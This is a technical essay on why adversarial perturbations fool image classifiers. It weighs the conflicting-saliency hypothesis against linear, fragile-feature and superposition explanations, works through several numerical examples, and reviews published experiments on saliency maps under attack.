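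A defender of the hypothesis might blame the data set for the PGD result. Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Improving Robustness for Vision Transformer with a Simple Dynamic Scanning Augmentation*, compared CIFAR-10 with larger photographs and observed that objects in CIFAR-10 tend to fill the frame. That leaves little background for attention to move to. Larger photographs seem to give a different result. Li, Feng and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness via Attention Transfer*, drew class activation maps for such photographs under PGD and found that successful attacks scatter attention or move it to irrelevant regions in three networks of different design. In two example images, the shift also tended to grow as the number of PGD steps increased from 2 to 8 to 16.

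Li and colleagues also compare a successful attack with a failed one, which Kotyan and Vargas did not do. In one picture, PGD changed the network's answer from "lorikeet" to "black swan" and attention moved a long way. In another, the network answered "mastiff" before and after the attack, and attention barely moved. Li and colleagues think this suggests a causal link. However, they show only one picture of each kind, and the maps appear to show what supports the predicted label. If so, the successful attack's maps are for two different classes, lorikeet and black swan, while the failed attack's maps are both for mastiff. Some of the difference would then come from the change of class rather than a movement of attention.

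*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) provides better support. Gu and Tresp used three attacks that perturb the whole image, one of them closely related to PGD, on a network trained on large photographs. With ordinary guided backpropagation, the maps for the predicted class looked the same before and after the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the diffusion that Kotyan and Vargas saw using the same method, although the networks and images were different. Gu and Tresp then sharpened the maps by subtracting one class's rescaled map from another's, which leaves only the pixels that favour one class over the other. For a picture of a vulture, the sharpened map highlighted the bird's head when the attack failed, but the wings when it succeeded and the network classified the picture as "kite". For a picture of a sheepdog, the highlighted area moved from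 the head to the background and other parts of the body.

Gu and Tresp also altered the pixels that a map marked as responsible for the wrong answer and counted how often the network became correct again. Altering the pixels marked by their sharpened maps restored accuracy better than altering those marked by other maps. This is closer to evidence of a cause, because it shows that the marked pixels matter to the mistake. It doesn't show that attention had to leave the object, since a network that mistakes a vulture for a kite because of the bird's wings is still using pixels that belong to the bird.

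### Later work

Kotyan and Vargas have returned to the hypothesis mostly in passing. Their 2022 paper on robustness gives it one sentence, in a list of proposed explanations. Kotyan (2023) says more in *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning*. He repeats the claim that attacks do not naively fool networks, but now calls the shift in attention "a probable cause" of misclassification, which is weaker than the earlier "proves".

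Kotyan's summary of the PGD result has also changed. The 2021 paper reported that the attack left the region of interest intact, but his survey says that the gradient-based attack "consistently scattered the attention from the object of interest". The survey cites the 2021 paper for this and presents no new experiment. The new wording makes the PGD result fit the hypothesis, but it omits the observation that fitted least well, which was that the Grad-CAM attention stayed in the same place.

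The 2023 paper on vision transformers follows a related idea without naming the hypothesis. A vision transformer normally cuts an image into a fixed grid of patches and reads each patch once. Kotyan and Vargas trained transformers on patches cut from random positions, so the same picture produced different patches each time. They then attacked 100 images with four methods that do not use gradients. The ordinary transformer still classified about 17 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and the one trained on random patches about 90 per cent. They attribute the difference to what they call adaptive attention, meaning that when a perturbation affects some patches, the network can use others.

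One of the paper's results doesn't fit the hypothesis, although the defence seems to be based on it. The threshold attack can change every pixel, which leaves the network no clean patches to rely on. Yet accuracy under that attack rose from zero to about 93 per cent, at least as large a gain as under Pixel Attack. The defence therefore probably didn't protect the network there by directing its attention away from the perturbation.

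No other group seems to have tested the hypothesis directly. The closest measurement comes from research on detecting inputs unlike a network's training data. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compares the Grad-CAM maps of clean and attacked images by their pixel-by-pixel squared difference and by a score for structural similarity. An attack that moved attention to another part of the image should produce a large difference and a low similarity. For one attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, the maps stayed very similar.

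That looks like quantitative evidence of naive fooling. But the maps seem to be those of the predicted class, and the four-cell example shows that such maps can match perfectly even when the ship and cat maps swap. Computing the same two measures separately for the true class and the wrong class, in both successful and failed attacks, would resolve much of the uncertainty in the 2021 results.

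## The opposing view that attacks change the evidence and not where the network looks

Kotyan and Vargas's results for PGD suggest that a network can change its answer while its attention stays on the ship. Several theories explain how this could happen. In all of them, an attack works by changing the evidence that the network finds in an image. The saliency maps may also shift to another part of the image, but the attack does not depend on that shift.

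Most of the researchers who proposed these theories were not arguing against conflicting saliency. The oldest theory predates the hypothesis by about four years and was a reply to researchers who blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Later ones were mostly responses to theories about overfitting, high-dimensional geometry or the shape of decision boundaries. Kotyan and Vargas mention the linear explanation and conflicting saliency one after the other in their review of earlier work, but don't compare their predictions.

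### The linear account

The idea that many tiny changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image file usually records each colour in 256 steps, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than one step. But a weighted sum of thousands of inputs also adds up the changes to those inputs, so their total effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single change gets larger.

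Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are linear enough to share this weakness. To test this, they devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the input in a single step of size $\varepsilon$. PGD later repeated this step many times at a smaller size. They tried FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ set to a quarter of the range from black to white. A network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

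Their simplest case was a classifier that separates 3s from 7s with a single weighted sum. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent using the same pattern, the signs of the weights, on every image. To a person, this pattern doesn't look like the difference between a 3 and a 7. If attention means the gradient map, a shift of attention can't explain the result, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same for every image.

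Goodfellow and colleagues once used the language of attention, describing the effect as "accidental steganography", in which a linear model is "forced to attend exclusively" to the signal that best matches its weights, even if other signals are much stronger. But a signal can match the weights at every pixel at once, so this kind of attention has no particular location in the image.

### A worked example

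Suppose a linear classifier chooses between "ship" and "cat" using the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each number has a weight of 0.025 in one class's logit and −0.025 in the other's, so its weight in the margin between the two logits is 0.05 or −0.05. For one photograph of a ship, the ship logit is 5 and the cat logit is 2, so the margin is 3.

An attacker now moves every number by 8/255 in the worst direction. Ignoring pixels that are already close to black or white, the gap changes by

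$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

The ship logit falls from 5.0 to 2.6 and the cat logit rises from 2.0 to 4.4, so the classifier outputs "cat". Changes of 5/255 would have been just enough to cause this error. Random changes of 8/255 up or down would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the gap between the two logits by about 0.09.

The gradient saliency maps for "ship" and "cat" show only the fixed weights, so the attack changes neither map. Adversarial examples therefore don't always require disturbed gradients.

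Maps with the completeness property do change, since their values must add up to the new logits. With integrated gradients and an all-black baseline, each number's contribution to the ship logit would fall by about 0.0008, and its contribution to the cat logit would rise by the same amount. The change is spread evenly over the whole picture, so attention still hasn't moved to any particular place.

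The example doesn't show that real networks behave this way. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear only inside each one. In the strictest version of the linear explanation, a clean image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

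The gradient maps can change each time the input crosses from one region to another, but the number of crossings doesn't determine how much they change, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted one digit's logits against the size of the perturbation, the curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong answers were stable over a wide range of perturbation sizes. How much a real network's maps change has to be measured.

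The linear account is weakest for the one-pixel attack, which led Vargas and Su to their hypothesis. In the example, changing one pixel as far as possible shifts the gap by at most 0.15, so the attacker would need about 20 pixels. A linear classifier with very unequal weights could be vulnerable to a single pixel, but that pixel would already be bright on the clean image's gradient map. If an attack makes a dark pixel on that map bright, some nonlinearity must be involved.

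### Saliency maps determine the direction of attack

Even without any diversion, attacks and saliency are closely related. Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, derived the relationship by treating the network as linear in a small neighbourhood of the image. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes each logit by $\delta^T \nabla_x S_c$, and the answer changes from "ship" to "cat" when

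$$\delta^T\left(\nabla_x S_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x S_{\text{ship}}\right) > S_{\text{ship}} - S_{\text{cat}}$$

The right-hand side is the margin. The smallest perturbation that exceeds it, measured by ordinary distance, points along the bracket on the left, which is the cat's gradient map minus the ship's. PGD finds the same direction without anyone drawing a map. With two classes and the usual loss, $L = -\log P_{\text{ship}}$, the gradient that PGD follows is

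$$\nabla_x L = P_{\text{cat}}\left(\nabla_x S_{\text{cat}} - \nabla_x S_{\text{ship}}\right)$$

and PGD keeps only its sign at each pixel.

Mangla and colleagues checked that a saliency map can serve as an attack. Finding the best wrong class takes extra computation, so they used only the true class's map and moved every input number against the sign of its gradient. They attacked a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, with $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Accuracy fell for both normally trained networks and networks trained to resist PGD.

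The attacker in this experiment takes the direction from the clean image's map, before any attention could have moved. This is another reason the link that Wang and colleagues found between saliency and successful attacks is weak evidence for diversion.

The signs of the saliency values matter here, but most published maps discard them. In the worked example, the ship and cat maps are exact negatives of each other, yet both appear as the same uniform grey if one plots absolute values. One could call this opposition a conflict of saliency, but it already exists in the clean photograph and the attack doesn't change it.

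### Predictive but fragile features

The linear account doesn't explain why a network would learn weights that are so easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the weights pick up real patterns in the data. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people can't see.

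They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

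A fragile feature, which they call non-robust, meets the first condition but not the second. The weighted sum in the worked example would be a non-robust feature if ships usually scored about 3 and cats about −3, because an attack that shifts the sum by 4.8 can reverse its sign.

To test whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They took an image of, say, a ship, chose another class, such as cat, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the result "cat" and added it to the new training set. In one version of the set they chose the new class at random, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, such as relabelling every ship as a cat and every cat as a frog. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct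 labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the more demanding version, because a network that learned from the visible ships would classify every ship in the test set as a cat. The networks must have learned something about real cats from the perturbations.

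In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" might also strengthen a few visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leak could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The leak does not explain the fixed-rule result well, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful and also fail to fool other networks.

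This result is a problem for the magician comparison, because a new network should not learn to recognise cats from perturbations that work purely as distractions. But Ilyas and colleagues did not measure saliency, so their experiment does not show where the network looks. A perturbation could carry real evidence for "cat" and also draw attention to one region, as a toaster patch might. They also used small changes across the whole image, so the result may not extend to one-pixel attacks. Repeating the relabelling with one-pixel attacks would help test this, because a single bright pixel could plausibly distract a network but seems unlikely to help one learn to recognise cats.

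### Features that interfere with each other

A more recent group of papers looks for the weakness in how networks store features. A layer represents an image as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space. But 20 dimensions have room for only 20 directions at right angles, so a network that represents 100 features in them must let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one, then reading off feature $j$ gives

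$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^T v_i$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because an ordinary image activates few features at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with a cat feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.2, the reading for the cat feature rises by 1. The same arithmetic applies to pixels in the linear account.

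Nelson Elhage and others suggested this link to adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it on small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Models store more features when each one is active less often, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition through the data. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Conversely, training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs made the models store fewer features per dimension. Interference was about twice as strong in the ordinary model they examined as in its robust counterpart.

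Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence for real networks, because they had no way to change superposition directly in one and see whether robustness followed. Instead they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These reconstructed the activity of a ResNet-18 better if it had been trained to resist attacks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351. FGSM raised it only to 128, so a large increase may be particular to stronger attacks. The increase under PGD might help explain the diffuse maps that Kotyan and Vargas saw with that attack, though Gorton and Lewis didn't record where in the image the features were active.

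*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connected this work to fragile features. It used the same kind of small model, with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). Adversarial training caused the model to drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training makes a model drop its fragile features, and the remaining ones then overlap less.

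This result is neat in large part because of the experiment's design. The attack could be a tenth as large as the average input, which by a rough calculation was at least four times the largest value a weak feature could take. The model also reconstructed its inputs instead of classifying them, so the weak features did not predict any label. They were fragile by construction but not useful in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues meant.

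In larger tests the pattern is less regular. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly a layer's activity is spread over a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to estimate how many features the layer effectively uses. If superposition were the cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce this number. It rose on simple two-class tasks, at most doubling, and fell by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers. The rise in deep layers disappeared in a version of the network a quarter as wide.

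These findings are hard to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's results for the same type of network, but the two groups used different images and different indirect measures of superposition. The findings do show that robust networks don't always have less superposition. Interference may still be one way attacks work.

### Conflict without a change of place

The superposition account comes closest to conflicting saliency in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They studied the last step of a classifier, where each class has a direction $w_c$ and its logit is $w_c^T h$, with $h$ the network's final summary of the image. If an attack moves $h$ from ship towards cat, along $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{ship}}$, the logit of any class $c$ changes in proportion to

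$$w_c^T\left(w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{ship}}\right)$$

If the summary has two dimensions, with ship direction (1, 0) and cat direction (0, 1), an attack that changes the summary by (−1, 1) lowers the ship logit by 1 and raises the cat logit by 1. The direction for a third class, such as dog, has to overlap with at least one of these because it lies in the same two dimensions. The dog logit stays the same if the dog direction is (1, 1)/√2 and falls by about 1.4 if it is (1, −1)/√2.

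The same movement therefore strengthens the wrong class and weakens the true one, and researchers have also measured both effects in images. The evidence for the two classes does conflict, as the hypothesis's name suggests. But $h$ combines information from the whole picture and has no spatial layout, so this conflict doesn't require a change in where the network looks. The attack could produce it by adding evidence in an empty corner or on the ship.

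Stevinson and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task in which each class has its own inputs and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could recompute the right answer after every attack, so they knew whether the network had made a mistake or the input had changed class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With eight classes in two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 11.1 per cent. The number of classes alone doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy was 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions.

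The perturbations that PGD found also matched the predicted ones closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the network in the main test was linear and the predicted direction is the same difference between two gradients that Mangla and colleagues derived. PGD follows the gradient, so it should find roughly that direction whether or not superposition is the cause.

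The image experiments used vision transformers with a narrowed layer just before the logits. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the ten classes shared two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when they had ten dimensions (0.16).

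But the wider networks were hardly any safer. PGD with an $\varepsilon$ of 2/255 reduced accuracy from 57.6 to 11.5 per cent in the narrowest network and from 89.1 to 13.8 per cent in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that vulnerability is not simply due to a lack of capacity. The result also suggests that overlap in the last layer influences an attack's side effects more than its chance of success. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and accept that it may not be necessary.

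The 2021 test's idea of complementary features would also fit this view, since strengthening one of two features that point in opposite directions weakens the other. Kotyan and Vargas also write that when altered pixels draw attention to another part of the image, the network gives more weight to another texture. The evidence therefore changes in their account too, but only after attention has moved. It is unclear what that order could mean in a ResNet, which has no separate step for selecting a location before weighing what is there.

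### Predictions that differ

Undoing part of a successful attack can distinguish the two views. If the attack diverted attention to one region, restoring the original pixels there should bring back the answer "ship", and restoring an equally large area elsewhere should have much less effect. In the linear example, the attack shifts the gap by 4.8 and needs only 3, so restoring about 38 per cent of the pixels is enough, wherever they are. Real networks would not be this uniform, but if the linear account is broadly right, PGD attacks should come closer to this pattern than to the first.

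The evidence accounts also predict that networks that learn similar features should be vulnerable to the same attacks, which diversion alone does not predict. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks transferred to another network 5 per cent of the time when the two networks' features were arranged differently, and 98 per cent when the arrangements were nearly identical. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found on MNIST that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an attacked digit, they assigned it the same wrong class in 84.6 per cent of cases. A defender of diversion could say that the same patterns are salient to both networks, but would need to explain why.

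The diversion hypothesis predicts that the true class's evidence stays in its original place while the wrong class's evidence appears somewhere else, and that this separation is greater in successful attacks than in failed ones. The linear and superposition accounts don't require either result. If researchers consistently found this pattern, even for perturbations that cover the whole image, those accounts would be missing something important.

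Reversing a perturbation might be the easiest way to test between the two views. Suppose that making one grey pixel much brighter turns a ship into a cat. Making it darker by the same amount should be about as eye-catching, so if the attack works by distraction, the darker pixel should distract the network about as much. In a linear classifier, darkening the pixel would instead make the network more confident of "ship". Reversing the whole-image attack in the worked example would raise the margin from 3 to 7.8.

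A defender of the hypothesis could reply that saliency depends on the class, so the darker pixel is not salient for "cat". That is fair, but it makes "salient for cat" mean much the same as "evidence for cat". The hypothesis would then differ from the opposing view only in claiming that the evidence must appear in a different place.

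## What it means for one class's saliency to dominate

Kotyan and Vargas say that after a Pixel Attack, the wrong class's distorted saliency dominates the attention for the correct class. Their hypothesis depends on what "dominate" means, but they don't define it.

"Dominate" could mean that the wrong class has a larger total saliency, that its gradients are larger, or that its saliency lies in a different part of the image. A difference in location would help explain why an attack works, but the other two would explain little.

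### A larger total

Suppose that "cat" dominates "ship" when the values on the cat map add up to more than those on the ship map. If the maps have the completeness property, each total is the class's logit, so

$$\sum_i M_{\text{cat}}(i) > \sum_i M_{\text{ship}}(i) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad S_{\text{cat}} > S_{\text{ship}}$$

The network prefers "cat" to "ship" exactly when the condition on the right holds. In the first four-cell example, the attack left the ship total at 5 and raised the cat total from 3 to 6. Saying that the cat's saliency came to dominate only repeats that the network changed its answer. The description would fit every successful attack, including one that added all its evidence for "cat" on the ship's hull.

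With integrated gradients, the totals match the logits slightly less closely, because each total is the class's logit for the image minus its logit for the baseline image. If the baseline is all black and its cat logit is 1 higher than its ship logit, a photograph whose cat logit is only 0.5 higher will have a smaller total for "cat" than for "ship". This mismatch comes from the researcher's choice of baseline, not from the attack.

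Dominance could also mean having the brightest cell, which is closer to the everyday sense of "salient" as standing out. This definition isn't circular, but an attack can succeed without meeting it. If the attack adds 3 to the last cell, the cat map becomes 1, 1, 1, 3 and "cat" wins by 6 to 5. The ship map is still 4, 1, 0, 0, so "ship" has the brightest cell.

Plain gradient maps lack completeness, so the class with the largest total saliency need not be the one the network predicts. In a linear classifier, the class with the larger weights has the larger total on every image, whether or not the classifier gets that image right. But one class's score could still be more sensitive to the pixels than another's.

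### Larger gradients

Kotyan and Vargas define their saliency maps as gradients of a class's probability. On that definition, "cat" might dominate if changing the pixels affected the cat's probability more than the ship's. To check whether this can happen, one can start from the logarithm of the softmax function:

$$\log P_c = S_c - \log \sum_k \exp S_k$$

The gradient of the left side is $\nabla P_c / P_c$. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Multiplying through by $P_c$ gives the formula mentioned earlier:

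$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big)$$

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers made of readable equations, derives the same formula and explains it as competition between classes. A feature increases a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the weighted average across all classes.

When "ship" and "cat" are the only classes, the formula reduces to

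$$\nabla P_{\text{ship}} = P_{\text{ship}}P_{\text{cat}}\left(\nabla S_{\text{ship}} - \nabla S_{\text{cat}}\right) = -\nabla P_{\text{cat}}$$

As with the two-class Grad-CAM maps discussed earlier, each class's gradient is the exact negative of the other's, so neither can dominate in size. The ship and cat maps are identical if one plots absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did. Kotyan and Vargas's printed formula instead takes the largest signed value among a pixel's three colours, and this way of combining colours can create small differences between the maps. For example, ship gradients of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 give 0.3 on the ship map, while the corresponding cat gradients of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.2 on the cat map.

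The size of both gradients also depends on $P_{\text{ship}}P_{\text{cat}}$, which is 0.25 when the classes are equally likely, 0.0475 when the cat has 95 per cent, and about 0.001 when it has 99.9 per cent. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) points out that the derivatives of the softmax function go to zero as one class takes all the probability. So a more confident wrong answer tends to have a fainter map, although "dominate" suggests a stronger one.

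A third class breaks the exact symmetry. Suppose that after an attack the network gives "ship" a probability of 0.04, "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.01. The formula then gives

$$\nabla P_{\text{ship}} = 0.0384\,\nabla S_{\text{ship}} - 0.0380\,\nabla S_{\text{cat}} - 0.0004\,\nabla S_{\text{dog}}$$

$$\nabla P_{\text{cat}} = -0.0380\,\nabla S_{\text{ship}} + 0.0475\,\nabla S_{\text{cat}} - 0.0095\,\nabla S_{\text{dog}}$$

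If the three logit gradients are equally long and at right angles, the cosine similarity between these two results is −0.98, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The cat's gradient is only 14 per cent longer than the ship's, although the network assigns "cat" almost 24 times the probability of "ship".

The cat's and ship's gradients are nearly symmetric only when "ship" is the clear runner-up. If the network assigned a probability of 0.001 to "ship" and 0.049 to "dog", the cat's gradient would be about 48 times as long as the ship's and would nearly mirror the dog's instead. But the ship's gradient would be small mainly because the formula multiplies it by $P_{\text{ship}}$, the low probability the network assigns to "ship". Comparing the sizes would then mostly restate the misclassification, as comparing the totals did.

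Researchers have seen the mirror images in practice. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, made Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU for networks trained to distinguish similar things, such as 200 species of bird. They chose images whose second most likely class had a probability above 10 per cent. The maps for the top two classes looked very similar when computed from the logits but complementary when computed from the probabilities, which Wang and Wang attributed to these two classes holding most of the probability. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment on randomly selected bird images and also found "almost complementary heatmaps". Both experiments used ordinary photographs, so an attack isn't needed to explain the complementary maps that Kotyan and Vargas noticed.

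This applies to the definition that Kotyan and Vargas printed, but they made their pixel maps with guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals, so the two classes' maps are no longer mirror images. In a two-class ResNet, a final feature sends a signal back towards the ship map if its weight for "ship" is larger than its weight for "cat", and towards the cat map if it is smaller. The two maps therefore start from separate sets of features, and one can come out brighter. But that brightness also depends on which later signals the guided rule blocks, so it doesn't measure how strongly the image supports either class.

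### Gradients of the logits

Using logits instead of probabilities removes the forced symmetry, so the cat's gradient really can be larger than the ship's. Unfortunately, the size of a logit gradient isn't fixed by what the network does. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered a network that adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

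$$\tilde S_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \tilde P_c(x) = P_c(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde S_c(x) = \nabla S_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 15 and 13 give the same probabilities as 5 and 3. Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit therefore leaves the network's probabilities unchanged for every possible image, but it can change the gradient maps. If $g$ is a large multiple of the brightness of one corner pixel, that pixel will stand out in the gradient maps of all classes.

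Subtracting the ship logit from every logit makes the new ship logit zero for all images, so its gradient map is blank and the cat's map dominates. Subtracting the cat logit instead makes the cat's map blank, so the ship's map dominates. The same perturbations work equally well on the original network and both modified versions, so which class has the larger logit gradient can't explain why they succeed.

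In practice, logit gradients in trained networks do have recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that this is because a logit also reflects how likely the image is among images of its class. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken this property. Strengthening it made gradient maps better at identifying pixels the network didn't need, and weakening it made them worse. A large cat gradient may therefore reflect what the network has learned about pictures of cats in general rather than how it chose between "cat" and "ship".

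Logit maps can also mislead about that choice. For one photograph of a seabird, Wang and Wang's network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 73 per cent and "black-footed albatross" 22 per cent. Blurring the areas with negative values on the albatross's logit map should have helped the albatross, but its probability fell below 5 per cent. Blurring the negative areas on its probability map raised it to about 84 per cent. The logit map did not show that some features supported the albatross but supported the fulmar even more.

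Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, showed that training can exploit the same weakness. They trained networks to sort iris images into seven classes, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses, and to produce Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the edges of the image. These networks had an accuracy score of 0.977, compared with 0.972 for networks trained to highlight regions that people had marked as important, so a user could not have told from the accuracy that the maps were meaningless.

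Piland and colleagues address this by computing the map from a class's logit minus the average of the other logits, which removes any term that all the logits share. After an epoch of misleading training on ImageNet, the new maps had changed much less than Grad-CAM's in three of four networks. In a ResNet, for example, the mean squared change was 0.057, compared with 0.232 for Grad-CAM. In the fourth network, a ConvNeXt, the new maps changed slightly more than Grad-CAM's (0.115 against 0.111), so the misleading training there probably did more than add a shared term.

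For an attack that turns a ship into a cat, the relevant comparison is with the cat alone, not with an average over 999 other classes. Piland and colleagues also tried subtracting only the strongest rival's logit, but on a DenseNet those maps changed more than Grad-CAM's (0.120 against 0.102). Even if this method worked perfectly, it couldn't show which class has larger gradients, because subtracting the ship's gradient from the cat's gives the same map as the reverse subtraction, with opposite signs. The two difference maps are therefore always equal in size, while the sizes of separate logit maps are arbitrary, so comparing sizes fails with either kind.

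### A different place

"Dominate" could instead mean that the evidence that makes the network answer "cat" is in a different part of the image from the evidence for "ship", perhaps on the altered pixel or in a stretch of water. This claim would be informative because it isn't true of every possible attack. An attack could add its evidence for "cat" on the hull, and the linear classifier in the previous section changed its answer without any change in its gradient maps. This reading is also the closest to Vargas and Su's magician, who makes the audience look at the wrong hand.

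Kotyan and Vargas's pixel maps fit this reading under Pixel Attack. Under PGD, however, the wrong class's Grad-CAM map moved onto the region the true class's map had occupied.

Logit maps can mislead too, since a term shared by both classes can put a bright spot in the corner of both maps. Subtracting the ship map from the cat map removes that spot, but the difference map of the attacked image can still mislead. In the first four-cell example, adding 3 to the cat map's first cell makes it equal to the ship map there. The difference map becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, which suggests that the evidence for "cat" is in the third cell, although the attack never touched that cell. Finding what the attack changed requires comparing the difference maps from before and after it. The change is 3, 0, 0, 0 for the attack on the ship and 0, 0, 0, 3 for the attack on the empty corner.

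### Why both maps together must change

There is a theorem that seems to support conflicting saliency. Boopathy and colleagues defined the two-class discrepancy as the average amount by which the maps of the true class $t$ and the wrong class $c$ change:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i \left|M_t(i) - M'_t(i)\right| + \sum_i \left|M_c(i) - M'_c(i)\right|\Big)$$

Here $M$ is a map of the clean image and $M'$ the corresponding map of the attacked one. They proved that if the maps have the completeness property, every successful attack has a discrepancy of at least half the margin:

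$$D \ge \frac{1}{2}\big(S_t(x) - S_c(x)\big)$$

The proof takes only a few lines. A class's logit can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes on its map, because increases and decreases in different cells can only cancel out. So the rise in the wrong class's logit plus the fall in the true class's logit is at most $2D$:

$$\big[S_c(x') - S_c(x)\big] + \big[S_t(x) - S_t(x')\big] \le 2D$$

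Rearranging the left side gives

$$\big[S_c(x') - S_t(x')\big] + \big[S_t(x) - S_c(x)\big] \le 2D$$

The first bracket is the wrong class's lead after the attack, which can't be negative if the attack succeeded. The second is the margin. Dropping the first bracket and dividing by two gives the theorem. The theorem doesn't include the size of the perturbation, so the limit holds for a perturbation of any size.

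The theorem applies only to the two maps together. An attacker can leave the ship map unchanged, but then the ship logit is also unchanged, and the cat map must change by at least the whole margin for the cat logit to overtake it. Earlier researchers had found it fairly easy to hide an attack from saliency maps, but Boopathy and colleagues noticed that those researchers had checked the map for only one class.

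### Trying to hide an attack

Boopathy and colleagues then searched for attacks that changed the network's prediction while changing the maps as little as possible. They used PGD to minimise the change in the maps plus a weighted penalty for failing to make the chosen wrong class lead by a small amount. They reduced the penalty's weight until the attack stopped working, to find the successful attack that changed the maps least. They repeated this for the true class's map alone, for the maps of the true and chosen wrong classes, and for the maps of all classes.

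Attacks that had to hide from both maps left the largest changes. On CIFAR-10 with CAM, the changes averaged 2.50 times the clean map's range of values when attacks had to hide from both classes' maps, and 1.95 times when they had to hide from the true class's map alone. The gap is modest, but as the perturbation limit grew, the remaining change also shrank only about a third as fast, in relative terms, when attacks had to hide from both maps as when they had to hide from one.

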